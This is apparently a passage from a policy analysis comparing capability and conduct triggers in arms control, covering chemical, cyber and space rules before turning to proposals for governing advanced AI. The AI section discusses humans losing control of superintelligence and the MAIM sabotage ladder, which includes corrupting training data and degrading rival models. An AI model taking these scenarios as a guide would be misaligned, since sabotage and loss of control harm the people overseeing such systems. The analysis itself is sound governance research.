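The rarer a dangerous capability is, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. Imagine 100 states, of which 5 are secretly building a weapon. An intelligence service detects 90 per cent of the real programmes, but also raises an alarm about 10 per cent of the innocent states. On average it will raise 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 true alarms and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 false ones, so only about one alarm in three is correct. Even a good service produces mostly false alarms here, because there are nineteen times as many innocent states as guilty ones.

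The service can adjust how much evidence it requires before it raises an alarm. The table compares the original service with one that requires more evidence and one that requires less.

| Evidence needed | Programmes detected | Innocent states accused | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Programmes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 60% | 1% | 3 | 0.95 | 76% | 2 |
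| Original | 90% | 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% | 0.5 |
| Less | 99% | 30% | 4.95 | 28.5 | 15% | 0.05 |

Which service is best depends on how its government responds to an alarm. If an alarm leads only to an inspection request, the least demanding service may be worth having. If it leads to an air strike, about a quarter of the strikes would hit an innocent state even with the most demanding service.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose that the original service investigates its 14 suspects again by a different method with the same error rates. It will accuse about 4 of the guilty states and 1 of the innocent ones both times, so 81 per cent of the remaining accusations are correct. In the earlier calculation, war required a chance of more than 80 per cent that Norland would commit aggression. An 81 per cent chance that Norland has a weapons programme justifies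 much less, because a state may build a weapon and never use it. Two checks are also often less independent than they look, because a single forged document or dishonest defector can mislead both.

In practice, intelligence services do not treat all states alike. If the original service already had good reason to narrow its list to ten suspects, including the five guilty ones, it would be right nine times in ten. This is a fair defence of paying more attention to states with a bad record, but it also means that a wrong initial suspicion can make weak evidence look strong, as happened with Iraq in 2003.

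False alarms also affect the state under suspicion, because if Norland expects punishment even when it complies, it has less to lose by cheating. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but they note that a deal is harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely.

### Proving an act and its author

An open invasion leaves little room for doubt about who is responsible, because tanks across a border are strong evidence of who sent them. Governments sometimes stage an incident to blame the victim, but with limited success. In 1939 German agents faked a Polish attack on a radio station before Germany invaded Poland, and the Soviet Union claimed that Finnish guns had shelled one of its villages before it attacked Finland. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after the war with Finland began.

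This near certainty comes late, as it did for Kuwait. Other governments may see the troops gathering beforehand, but they must again guess intentions from capability, with the usual false alarms.

A conduct trigger can also leave doubt when the act is covert. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) observes that everyone would recognise a large military strike, while cyber attacks, sabotage and assassination might remain hidden. A threat to punish such acts deters less if the attacker expects to escape blame.

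Suppose that someone blows up a bridge in Southland and that any of five states, Norland among them, could have done it. Forensic evidence matches the real culprit 90 per cent of the time and any innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. If all five were equally likely at first and the evidence matches Norland, the chance that Norland did it is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

This figure is about twice the 32 per cent for hidden weapons, even though the error rates are the same, because the investigators know that somebody attacked the bridge and have only five suspects. The advantage shrinks if the explosion might have been an accident, or if the culprit planted evidence against Norland.

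Even strong evidence of who carried out an attack may not persuade every government. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and several other countries recovered parts of a torpedo and concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired it. North Korea denied this. China would not accept a finding against its ally, and in July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out.

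Attribution can also take years. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyan agents in November 1991, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya the following spring. Libya handed the men over in 1999, and a Scottish court convicted one of them. The delay mattered less because the response was sanctions, but a state under continuing covert attack could not wait three years to learn who was attacking it.

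## Which trigger do rules on chemical, cyber and space weapons use?

Toxic chemicals, hacking tools and satellites all have civilian uses, so negotiators could not ban them outright. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban on use with limits on capability, while the UN's norms for cyber operations deal almost entirely with conduct. Governments still disagree about space, where Russia and China want to keep weapons out of orbit and Britain and its allies have preferred rules on behaviour.

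### Chemicals and their purposes

Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A ban on every chemical that can kill would close much of the chemical industry, but a ban on a fixed list of poisons would miss new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids both problems with its general purpose criterion. The treaty text, reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, counts any poisonous chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the kind and amount fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

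Nobody can measure a state's intended purpose, but the clause on types and quantities gives inspectors something they can check. For example, thiodiglycol is used in some inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. If Norland's ink makers need 50 tonnes a year and Norland buys 500, then 450 tonnes are not needed for ink.

The Convention also has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals that need closer monitoring. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses. A state may hold a total of no more than one tonne of these, for research, medical or protective purposes. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A state must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, an Indian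 government guide, a new member has 30 days to make its first declarations. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check them.

Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look routinely, but whether a chemical is illegal depends on the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use huge amounts of it, yet a barrel of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an air force plans to drop it on a town. The one-tonne cap, by contrast, is an ordinary agreed limit. One tonne is tiny next to the roughly 40,000 tonnes Russia declared in the 1990s and too little to fight a long chemical war, though a tonne of sarin could still kill a great many people.

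By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. It has had less success with undeclared stockpiles. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

### Finding the culprit in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had fired it. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them away by the following summer.

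Reports of chlorine attacks began before the removal was complete. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which again had no power to name a culprit. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW–UN team that had this power. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It blamed the armed group Islamic State for using mustard gas.

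The evidence on Khan Shaykhun shows how limits on capability can help with attribution. Laboratories found that impurities in the sarin matched those in a precursor from the stockpile Syria surrendered in 2014. Investigators also used witness accounts, flight information and analysis of the crater. They did not visit the town because they considered it too dangerous. Russia objected to this, and in late 2017 it vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

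In June 2018, members of the Convention moved the work to a body without a veto, voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible. Its new team reported in January 2023 on an attack in Douma that had killed 43 people in April 2018. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two chlorine cylinders found there. It considered and rejected a former OPCW inspector's argument that someone had probably placed them by hand.

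This finding took almost five years. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian sites a week after the attack, relying on their own intelligence and without the Security Council's authority. The main collective penalty was a mild one, imposed in 2021, when the Convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote among them. Russia and China had already vetoed UN sanctions in 2017. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected with the old chemical programme, far more than he had declared. The inspectors' count had been incomplete and the attribution slow, but each helped make up for gaps in the other.

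### Why nobody counts cyber weapons

A hacking tool costs nothing to copy and fits on a memory stick. Companies use similar tools to test their own defences, and a spy who has broken into a power company's network may also be able to switch off the power. Even a complete count of a government's tools would be a poor measure of its capability, because one unknown flaw in a common operating system may be more useful than a thousand old programs. An attacking tool often depends on such a flaw and stops working once the manufacturer fixes it. A government that showed its arsenal to inspectors could therefore destroy much of its value. This is an extreme case of the conflict between inspection and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

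Cyber capabilities can also spread quickly. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used it in May to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and in June to spread NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars of damage. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. A rule based on the tools each state had developed would have counted EternalBlue against the United States.

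In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of about 40 states, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. Security researchers protested that the wording would also stop them from sharing information needed to repair flaws, and members narrowed it in 2017.

### The eleven norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour in peacetime. Under three of them, a state should not intentionally damage another state's critical infrastructure, attack that state's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its own territory for unlawful cyber acts.

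Most of the other norms are about care or cooperation. States should work together on security, help prosecute criminal and terrorist use, answer requests for assistance, protect their own infrastructure, respect human rights and report software flaws responsibly. They should consider all the relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution, before drawing conclusions. Under the remaining norm, states should keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions. This norm comes closest to limiting capability, but it sets no numerical limit.

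States can disagree about how the cyber norms apply. Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and the norms do not list ordinary espionage among the acts to avoid. A state that secretly enters a power grid and waits there may not have damaged anything yet, but it has gained the ability to do so.

### Blaming and punishing a hacker

Investigators compare the attacker's code, servers, working hours and targets with those in earlier cases. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or information from inside the attacker's network. Ministers then decide whether to accuse anyone in public, weighing the risk that the best evidence would reveal how an agency got it.

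Attackers can plant evidence that points to someone else. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features of earlier North Korean software. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of these features was forged. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but only after more than two and a half years.

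States have mostly responded to cyber operations with milder measures. In December 2015, months after the experts had agreed on the norm against attacking infrastructure, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States charged Russian officers with the attack in 2020. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over an attack on government services. In April 2018 Dutch agents caught four Russian officers with hacking equipment in a car park beside the OPCW's headquarters, and the Netherlands expelled them. The EU's first cyber sanctions, in 2020, covered that operation as well as WannaCry and NotPetya.

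Mild responses make sense when the evidence is uncertain and engineers can repair the damage. They have not stopped the attacks, though it is hard to know how many more there would have been otherwise. Western governments say Russian military hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe about an hour before the 2022 invasion. Those governments did not publicly blame Russia until May, and by then they had imposed far heavier sanctions for the invasion itself.

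### The UN's cyber talks in 2026

Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that a UN working group reached consensus in July 2025, after four years, on creating a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It replaced a series of temporary groups dating back to 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled meetings of the mechanism's thematic groups for 7–11 December.

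The mechanism's mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with weaker defences, with a review in 2030 (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*). It has no power to investigate an attack or punish anyone. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that the mechanism could stall if members treated its consensus rule as a demand for unanimity.

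NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that in July Russia again called for legally binding agreements. Western governments have generally answered that international law already applies to cyber operations and that states should first follow the norms they already have. They also fear that a treaty would give governments new grounds for controlling online speech. A treaty would make breaches easier to condemn in law, but malicious software would still be as hard to count and its users as hard to identify.

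### Weapons in orbit or behaviour in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty, which they revised in 2014, to ban placing any weapon in space and the threat or use of force against objects there. The draft combines the two triggers, although most of the dispute has been over the ban on placement.

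The United States and its allies object that the draft has no effective means of verification and leaves out ground-launched anti-satellite missiles (News India Times, *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty*, 2026). China destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007. Russia did the same in 2021, and the debris forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. Defining a weapon is also difficult, because a satellite that can tow away a dead satellite, as a Chinese one did in 2022, could presumably tow away a working one too.

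Britain therefore proposed focusing on behaviour. General Assembly Resolution 75/36, which passed by 164 votes to 12 in December 2020, asked states to describe which actions in space they considered responsible or threatening. One example might be flying a satellite close to another country's without warning. Others can often observe this without knowing what the approaching satellite carries. Britain's representative argued in 2024 that this approach covered the full range of threats to, from and in space, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

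Russia and China reply that "responsible" is vague, that powerful states will interpret it to suit themselves, and that voluntary rules do not stop anyone from putting weapons in orbit. In 2023, a supporter of a binding agreement complained in the United Nations record that Western countries had avoided or blocked talks on one for 15 years. India has tried to keep some distance from both camps. It prefers a binding, verifiable treaty but has warned that behaviour in space is hard to verify.

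The rule on anti-satellite missile tests is narrower and covers a much more visible act. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test ground-launched missiles that destroy satellites, and more than 30 states have since made the same pledge. Radars can track the launch and the debris, so a breach would be obvious. Russia and China have not joined. They point out that the United States had already carried out such tests, and that the pledge lets it keep the missiles and even use them. This is a fair complaint about equality, but the pledge still helps everyone who operates satellites, because debris can hit any country's satellites.

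| UN vote | What it asks for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2022 | No destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | 154 | 8 | 10 |
| Committee, 2024 | Norms of responsible behaviour | 166 | 8 | 5 |
| Committee, 2024 | No first placement of weapons in space | 123 | 52 | 6 |
| Assembly, 2025 | No first placement of weapons in space | 123 | 52 | 5 |
| Assembly, 2025 | General call to prevent an arms race in space | 177 | 2 | 1 |

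Breaking Defense reported the 2022 vote, and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) gives the figures for 2025. The UN has 193 members, so at least 96 must have voted for both approaches in 2024 (166 + 123 − 193 = 96). About half of the members therefore see no contradiction between them. The committee also voted that year to merge two rival working groups into one, which is due to run until 2028 and decides by consensus.

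Positions had changed little by October 2026. Russia again proposed legal commitments against weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). Russia and Belarus criticised Golden Dome, an American missile defence plan that includes interceptors in orbit, in a joint statement reported in Vesti's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе*. In 2025 the United States and Israel had cast the only votes against the general call to prevent an arms race, which the committee had approved without a vote the year before.

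### Conditions that favour each trigger

Five conditions explain much of the difference between these rules. A capability trigger works better if others can count the dangerous objects and tell military ones from civilian ones. It is also more valuable if harm comes quickly and nobody can undo it, because waiting for a forbidden act is then more dangerous. A conduct trigger works better if others can see the forbidden act and identify who committed it.

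| Condition | Chemical weapons | Cyber tools | Space weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others count them? | Large stocks, but not small batches | No | Satellites, but not always what they carry |
| Can others separate military from civilian use? | For nerve agents, but not chlorine | Rarely | Often not |
| How fast is the harm? | Minutes to hours | Seconds to months | Seconds for a collision |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Not the deaths | Often | Not high-altitude debris, for decades |
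| Is the act visible? | Usually, though its author may not be | Often not for some time | Explosions are, interference less so |

The speed of an act matters because others need time to respond. Suppose an act does its harm evenly over *D* days, and others need *A* days to identify the culprit and stop it. If *A* is smaller than *D*, they can prevent a share 1 − *A*/*D* of the harm. If an occupation would last 200 days and others can stop it after 10, they can prevent 95 per cent of the harm. If a cyber attack is over in a day and attribution takes 75, the response prevents none of the harm and can only help the victim recover or discourage the next attack.

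The conditions fit the chemical and cyber rules fairly well. States can count nerve agents, so they agreed to a cap, but they regulate chlorine by its purpose and use. The UN cyber norms concentrate on acts because states cannot count hacking tools. In space, self-interest explains states' proposals at least as well as the conditions do. Russia and China's draft would block American interceptors in orbit but not their own ground-based missiles, while the United States proposed banning tests it no longer needed.

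### A nuclear weapon in orbit

In February 2024, American media reported that Russia was trying to develop a space-based nuclear anti-satellite weapon, according to TAG24's *UN resolution against arms race in space fails due to Russian veto*. Russia denied it. An American nuclear test above the Pacific in 1962 disabled several satellites, some of them weeks later, and thousands of satellites are now in low orbits.

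This case does not fit the list well. The harm would be fast, widespread and hard to reverse, which favours acting before anyone detonates the weapon. A nuclear warhead in orbit has no civilian use, and even one would be too many, so the Outer Space Treaty sets the limit at zero. Counting is still hard, because nobody has a right to inspect a Russian satellite before launch, and observers on the ground might be unable to tell whether it carried a warhead. The explosion would be unmistakable, but a conduct trigger based on it would come too late to save the satellites.

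In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the text, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Russia's veto* (2024). Russia argued that the resolution should have covered all weapons in space. Because Russia had wanted a wider ban for years, its veto is weak evidence that it was building a nuclear weapon for use in space.

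Speed and irreversibility determine how much others would gain from a capability trigger, while countability, separation and visibility determine whether they can use one. Where early action is valuable but the evidence is poor, governments can still take steps that do little harm if their suspicions are wrong, such as spreading a service across more satellites, keeping spares ready to launch and asking for inspections before launch. Destroying a suspicious satellite would need much stronger evidence and could itself create harmful debris.

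## Which trigger do proposals for governing advanced AI use?

Most of the prominent proposals use a capability trigger or an agreed limit. They respond to the fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would do fast and irreversible harm or make its owner too strong for anyone to punish. The main alternative is for the leading state to show convincingly that it would not abuse such power, so that other states can safely judge it by its conduct.

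### A lead that nobody could reverse

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get its way across every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. They suggest that the United States might gain one if AI helped it design new weapons, carry out devastating cyber attacks or run very effective influence operations abroad. A small lead could also grow into a large one, because better AI speeds up work on the next generation. The equivalent in the earlier bargaining example would be for Southland's chance of winning a war to fall to almost nothing within a year. A conduct trigger would then be useless, since Norland would have no reason to do anything forbidden until nobody could respond.

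Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a shift of this kind could lead to war, doubts that AI would produce one between nuclear powers. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI would not provide a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state or a perfect defence against its missiles. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

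A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 missile launchers, any one of which could destroy a city, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher.

Fearon's argument is stronger against the conquest of a nuclear power than against lesser forms of coercion. By his own earlier reasoning, a declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept even if nobody invades it. States without nuclear weapons also lack the protection he describes. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion, and a trigger that applies only to powerful states would not cover this danger.

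Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Each side might then enter a war expecting to win.

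Rendall and his co-authors also warn that humans could lose control of superintelligence. The state responsible might have attacked nobody and intended no harm, so a conduct trigger that covers only aggression would not apply. Other states could add reckless development to the list of forbidden acts, but they would need to agree on what was reckless before anyone knew how the AI would behave.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

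In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and the prospect of sabotage would deter such bids. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attack because each could destroy the other in return.

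The three authors gave rivals two reasons to act. The bid might succeed and let one state dominate the rest, or it might fail because the developers lost control of their AI, and everyone might suffer. Rivals would therefore be in danger before the leading state had attacked anyone.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a policy. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney presents the argument as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and so use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise expect capable states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems an imminent danger to their survival. The policy is a set of measures to make those threats more predictable. The forecast could be correct even if the policy fails, and evidence that states might sabotage one another does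 not show that the result would be stable.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treated an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, as an especially dangerous step, but they set no numerical threshold for a bid for dominance. A secret government project to automate AI research and leave every rival behind would clearly count as such a bid and an ordinary commercial model would not, but many projects would fall between the two.

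MAIM uses mainly a capability trigger, because Norland's rivals would object to its AI project for the power it might produce. The word "bid" suggests a conduct trigger, since launching a project is an act, but without a treaty Norland has no duty to refrain from AI research. Judgements about the government's aims would still affect how other states applied the trigger.

The proposed responses form a ladder:

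1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project to learn how it is progressing and what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for instance by altering training data or degrading the model so that it performs badly.
3. Rivals openly use cyber attacks against a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. They attack data centres with missiles or other physical weapons, though the authors thought this was probably unnecessary.
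5. In desperate circumstances, they threaten targets unrelated to AI or escalate to wider hostilities.

The ladder starts with the mildest measures, but even its second step is sabotage, which is usually unlawful.

### Objections to MAIM

The most serious early objection was that nobody would know where the red line was. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that deterrence required earlier and clearer limits. If rivals waited until a state had begun to automate its AI research, they might not have time to recognise this and respond. The line is also hard to see because automation is gradual. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI engineers rely on AI systems that write code.

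Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate. This reply is partly reasonable, since red lines between nuclear powers have often been vague, but vagueness is more dangerous with AI. A government knows whether it has launched a missile, but the managers of an AI project may not know whether their next training run will produce something that a rival regards as a threat to its survival. If they cannot tell when they are approaching the limit, the threat of sabotage will discourage either too much research or too little.

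Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. A nuclear attack does enormous damage even if it only partly succeeds, while damage to a data centre may delay a project by only a few months. Suppose Norland can train its model at any of five data centres, and a saboteur has an independent 70 per cent chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling all five is only 17 per cent. Norland can also learn from the first attack, guard against insiders and spread its work over more sites.

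Supporters of MAIM can point out that large AI projects have many weak points besides their buildings. They depend on specialised chips, huge amounts of electricity and a small number of researchers, and a delay may be enough if it lets others catch up or negotiate. This argument is more convincing for a project that needs all its resources in one place. But MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, and every government has an interest in protecting its own. In his later chapter, Mueller lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack. A state that protected its project while its rivals' projects stayed vulnerable could stop theirs and continue its own.

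Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also worried about escalation, because a government whose data centre has just exploded may not accept that the attack was limited, particularly if the data centre also served its armed forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed agreeing on the steps of the escalation ladder in advance and building important data centres away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics more generally that the impulse to sabotage would exist with or without MAIM, and that the right stabilising measures could make it less dangerous.

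Their reply is fair if great powers would attack a rival's AI project anyway, because the comparison is then between unplanned attacks and better managed ones. But a published doctrine could make attacks more likely by presenting them as normal. The United States twice decided not to attack a nuclear programme that it expected to succeed, so the forecast that great powers would attack is less certain than the argument requires. The doctrine would do more good if governments adopted its communication measures first and left the threats vague.

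### Export controls

The United States already uses a capability trigger for a much less severe measure. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if its performance exceeds certain levels, whoever the buyer is. American officials cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, but a Chinese company with a clean record faces the same restrictions, so the rule itself concerns capability. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the necessary equipment, introduced related controls in 2023.

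These controls are a form of denial, meant to slow the growth of China's AI capability whether or not China starts a particular project. They are also much easier to defend legally than sabotage.

Washington has changed the level several times. In 2023 it closed a gap that had let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell versions designed to fall just under the limits. In 2025 it stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, then allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The newest chips remained under tighter restrictions.

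This history shows that a government can change a capability limit for reasons unrelated to the danger the limit was meant to address, since taking a share of a chip's price does not make the chip safer. Even if the controls slow China now, they give it a strong reason to build a chip industry that its rivals cannot influence.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Abecassis helped to write a much stricter proposal at MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a complete draft treaty. They believe that AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

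The draft's main limits are compute thresholds, which depend on the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring and approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |

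Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The ban would have covered several well-known models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and his co-authors compare the ban with the Washington Naval Treaty, which required navies to scrap ships they already had. States could keep running existing models, but would be monitored if they used large groups of chips to do so.

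The draft treaty limits computation as a second choice to limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The limit is also meant to take effect before a dangerous model exists, because after that states would have to control how people used the model as well as how they trained the next one. Since better methods let developers do more with the same computation, the draft also restricts research that would advance general AI or make the treaty harder to verify.

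A state that has signed has agreed to these limits, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a breach. Under the draft, unauthorised AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Other parties would therefore have to prove what Norland had done, but not its aim. This makes enforcement simpler, but it would attribute the same aim to a careless university and a secret military programme.

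### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A party may take them if it has credible evidence that anyone is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the main articles. Except in emergencies, parties should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

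Under the article, an action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party taking it must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. That party may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. A state that found Norland training a forbidden model could destroy the data centre, but it would have to stop once Norland had surrendered its chips or destroyed them.

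Article XII covers states that never signed, for which the limits are a capability trigger chosen by others and backed by the possible use of force. Scher and his co-authors rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. Their argument stretches the law considerably, because a training run is not an actual or imminent armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states outside it.

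A state that withdrew would face the same threat. It would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge, citing North Korea, that penalties may not stop a determined government. They aim to make leaving unattractive, and they mention stronger options such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A government unsure about the treaty might refuse to join rather than accept such terms.

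One proposal cites the bombing of Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, though the results were not encouraging. Data centres may be easier targets because they are large, and a state that relied on foreign chips might need years to replace them. But people can copy a trained model and move it, so bombing the data centre would not necessarily eliminate it. An early attack on a training run would do more to stop a project than a late one, but the evidence would be weakest at that stage.

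In the earlier calculation, the prospect of human extinction would make *L* so large that even a fairly small probability could justify very severe measures. But *C*, the cost of the response, is also much larger if the target has nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to avoid. The proposal describes military action as a last resort and acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

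### Who would decide

The MIRI draft gives the most power over formal decisions to the two states that most need to be restrained. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and could make active decisions only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a short-notice inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. This resembles the Security Council veto, though the draft partly offsets it by letting each state run its own verification and refuse approval for any monitored training run.

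Article XII lets a party act alone and face the Council's review afterwards, so a veto cannot stop it from acting. But if the United States or China acted, it could block a finding against itself. The high-level panel that objected to unilateral preventive war in 2004 would presumably have objected to Article XII too.

The number of states entitled to act also matters. Suppose five states watch a rival, and each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wrongly concluding that the rival is building superintelligence. If the rival does have such a project, each state has a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. The table shows the results if the states' judgements are independent.

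| Rule for action | Chance of wrongful action in a year | Chance of acting against a real project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state may act | 23% | 99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.1% | 68% |

Allies share intelligence and make similar mistakes, so requiring them to agree would help less than if they judged independently. It still makes sense to let one state demand an explanation or an inspection but require several to approve an attack. The draft does the opposite in one respect, because it requires the whole Council's consent for a short-notice inspection but not for a Protective Action.

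Another proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, extends MAIM and draws on earlier plans for centralised international control. It assumes that AI able to function like "a country of geniuses" could arrive before 2030. It is meant to address domination by one state, unelected control of AI, loss of human control, and the danger that a state facing domination will cripple its rival's projects. Involving several states could reduce the risk of two great powers imposing a settlement on everyone else. But unless the states must agree before any of them uses force, adding states also creates more opportunities for a mistaken attack.

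### Whether rivals would accept a limit

Two models differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would persuade rivals to stop. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that in a race already under way, the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone.

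A simplified example shows how both could be right. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a state, and racing brings a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 10. Each side's expected loss from catastrophe is then 1.5, whether one state races or both do. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Norland pauses | 0 | −1.5 |
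| Norland races | −0.5 | −1.0 |

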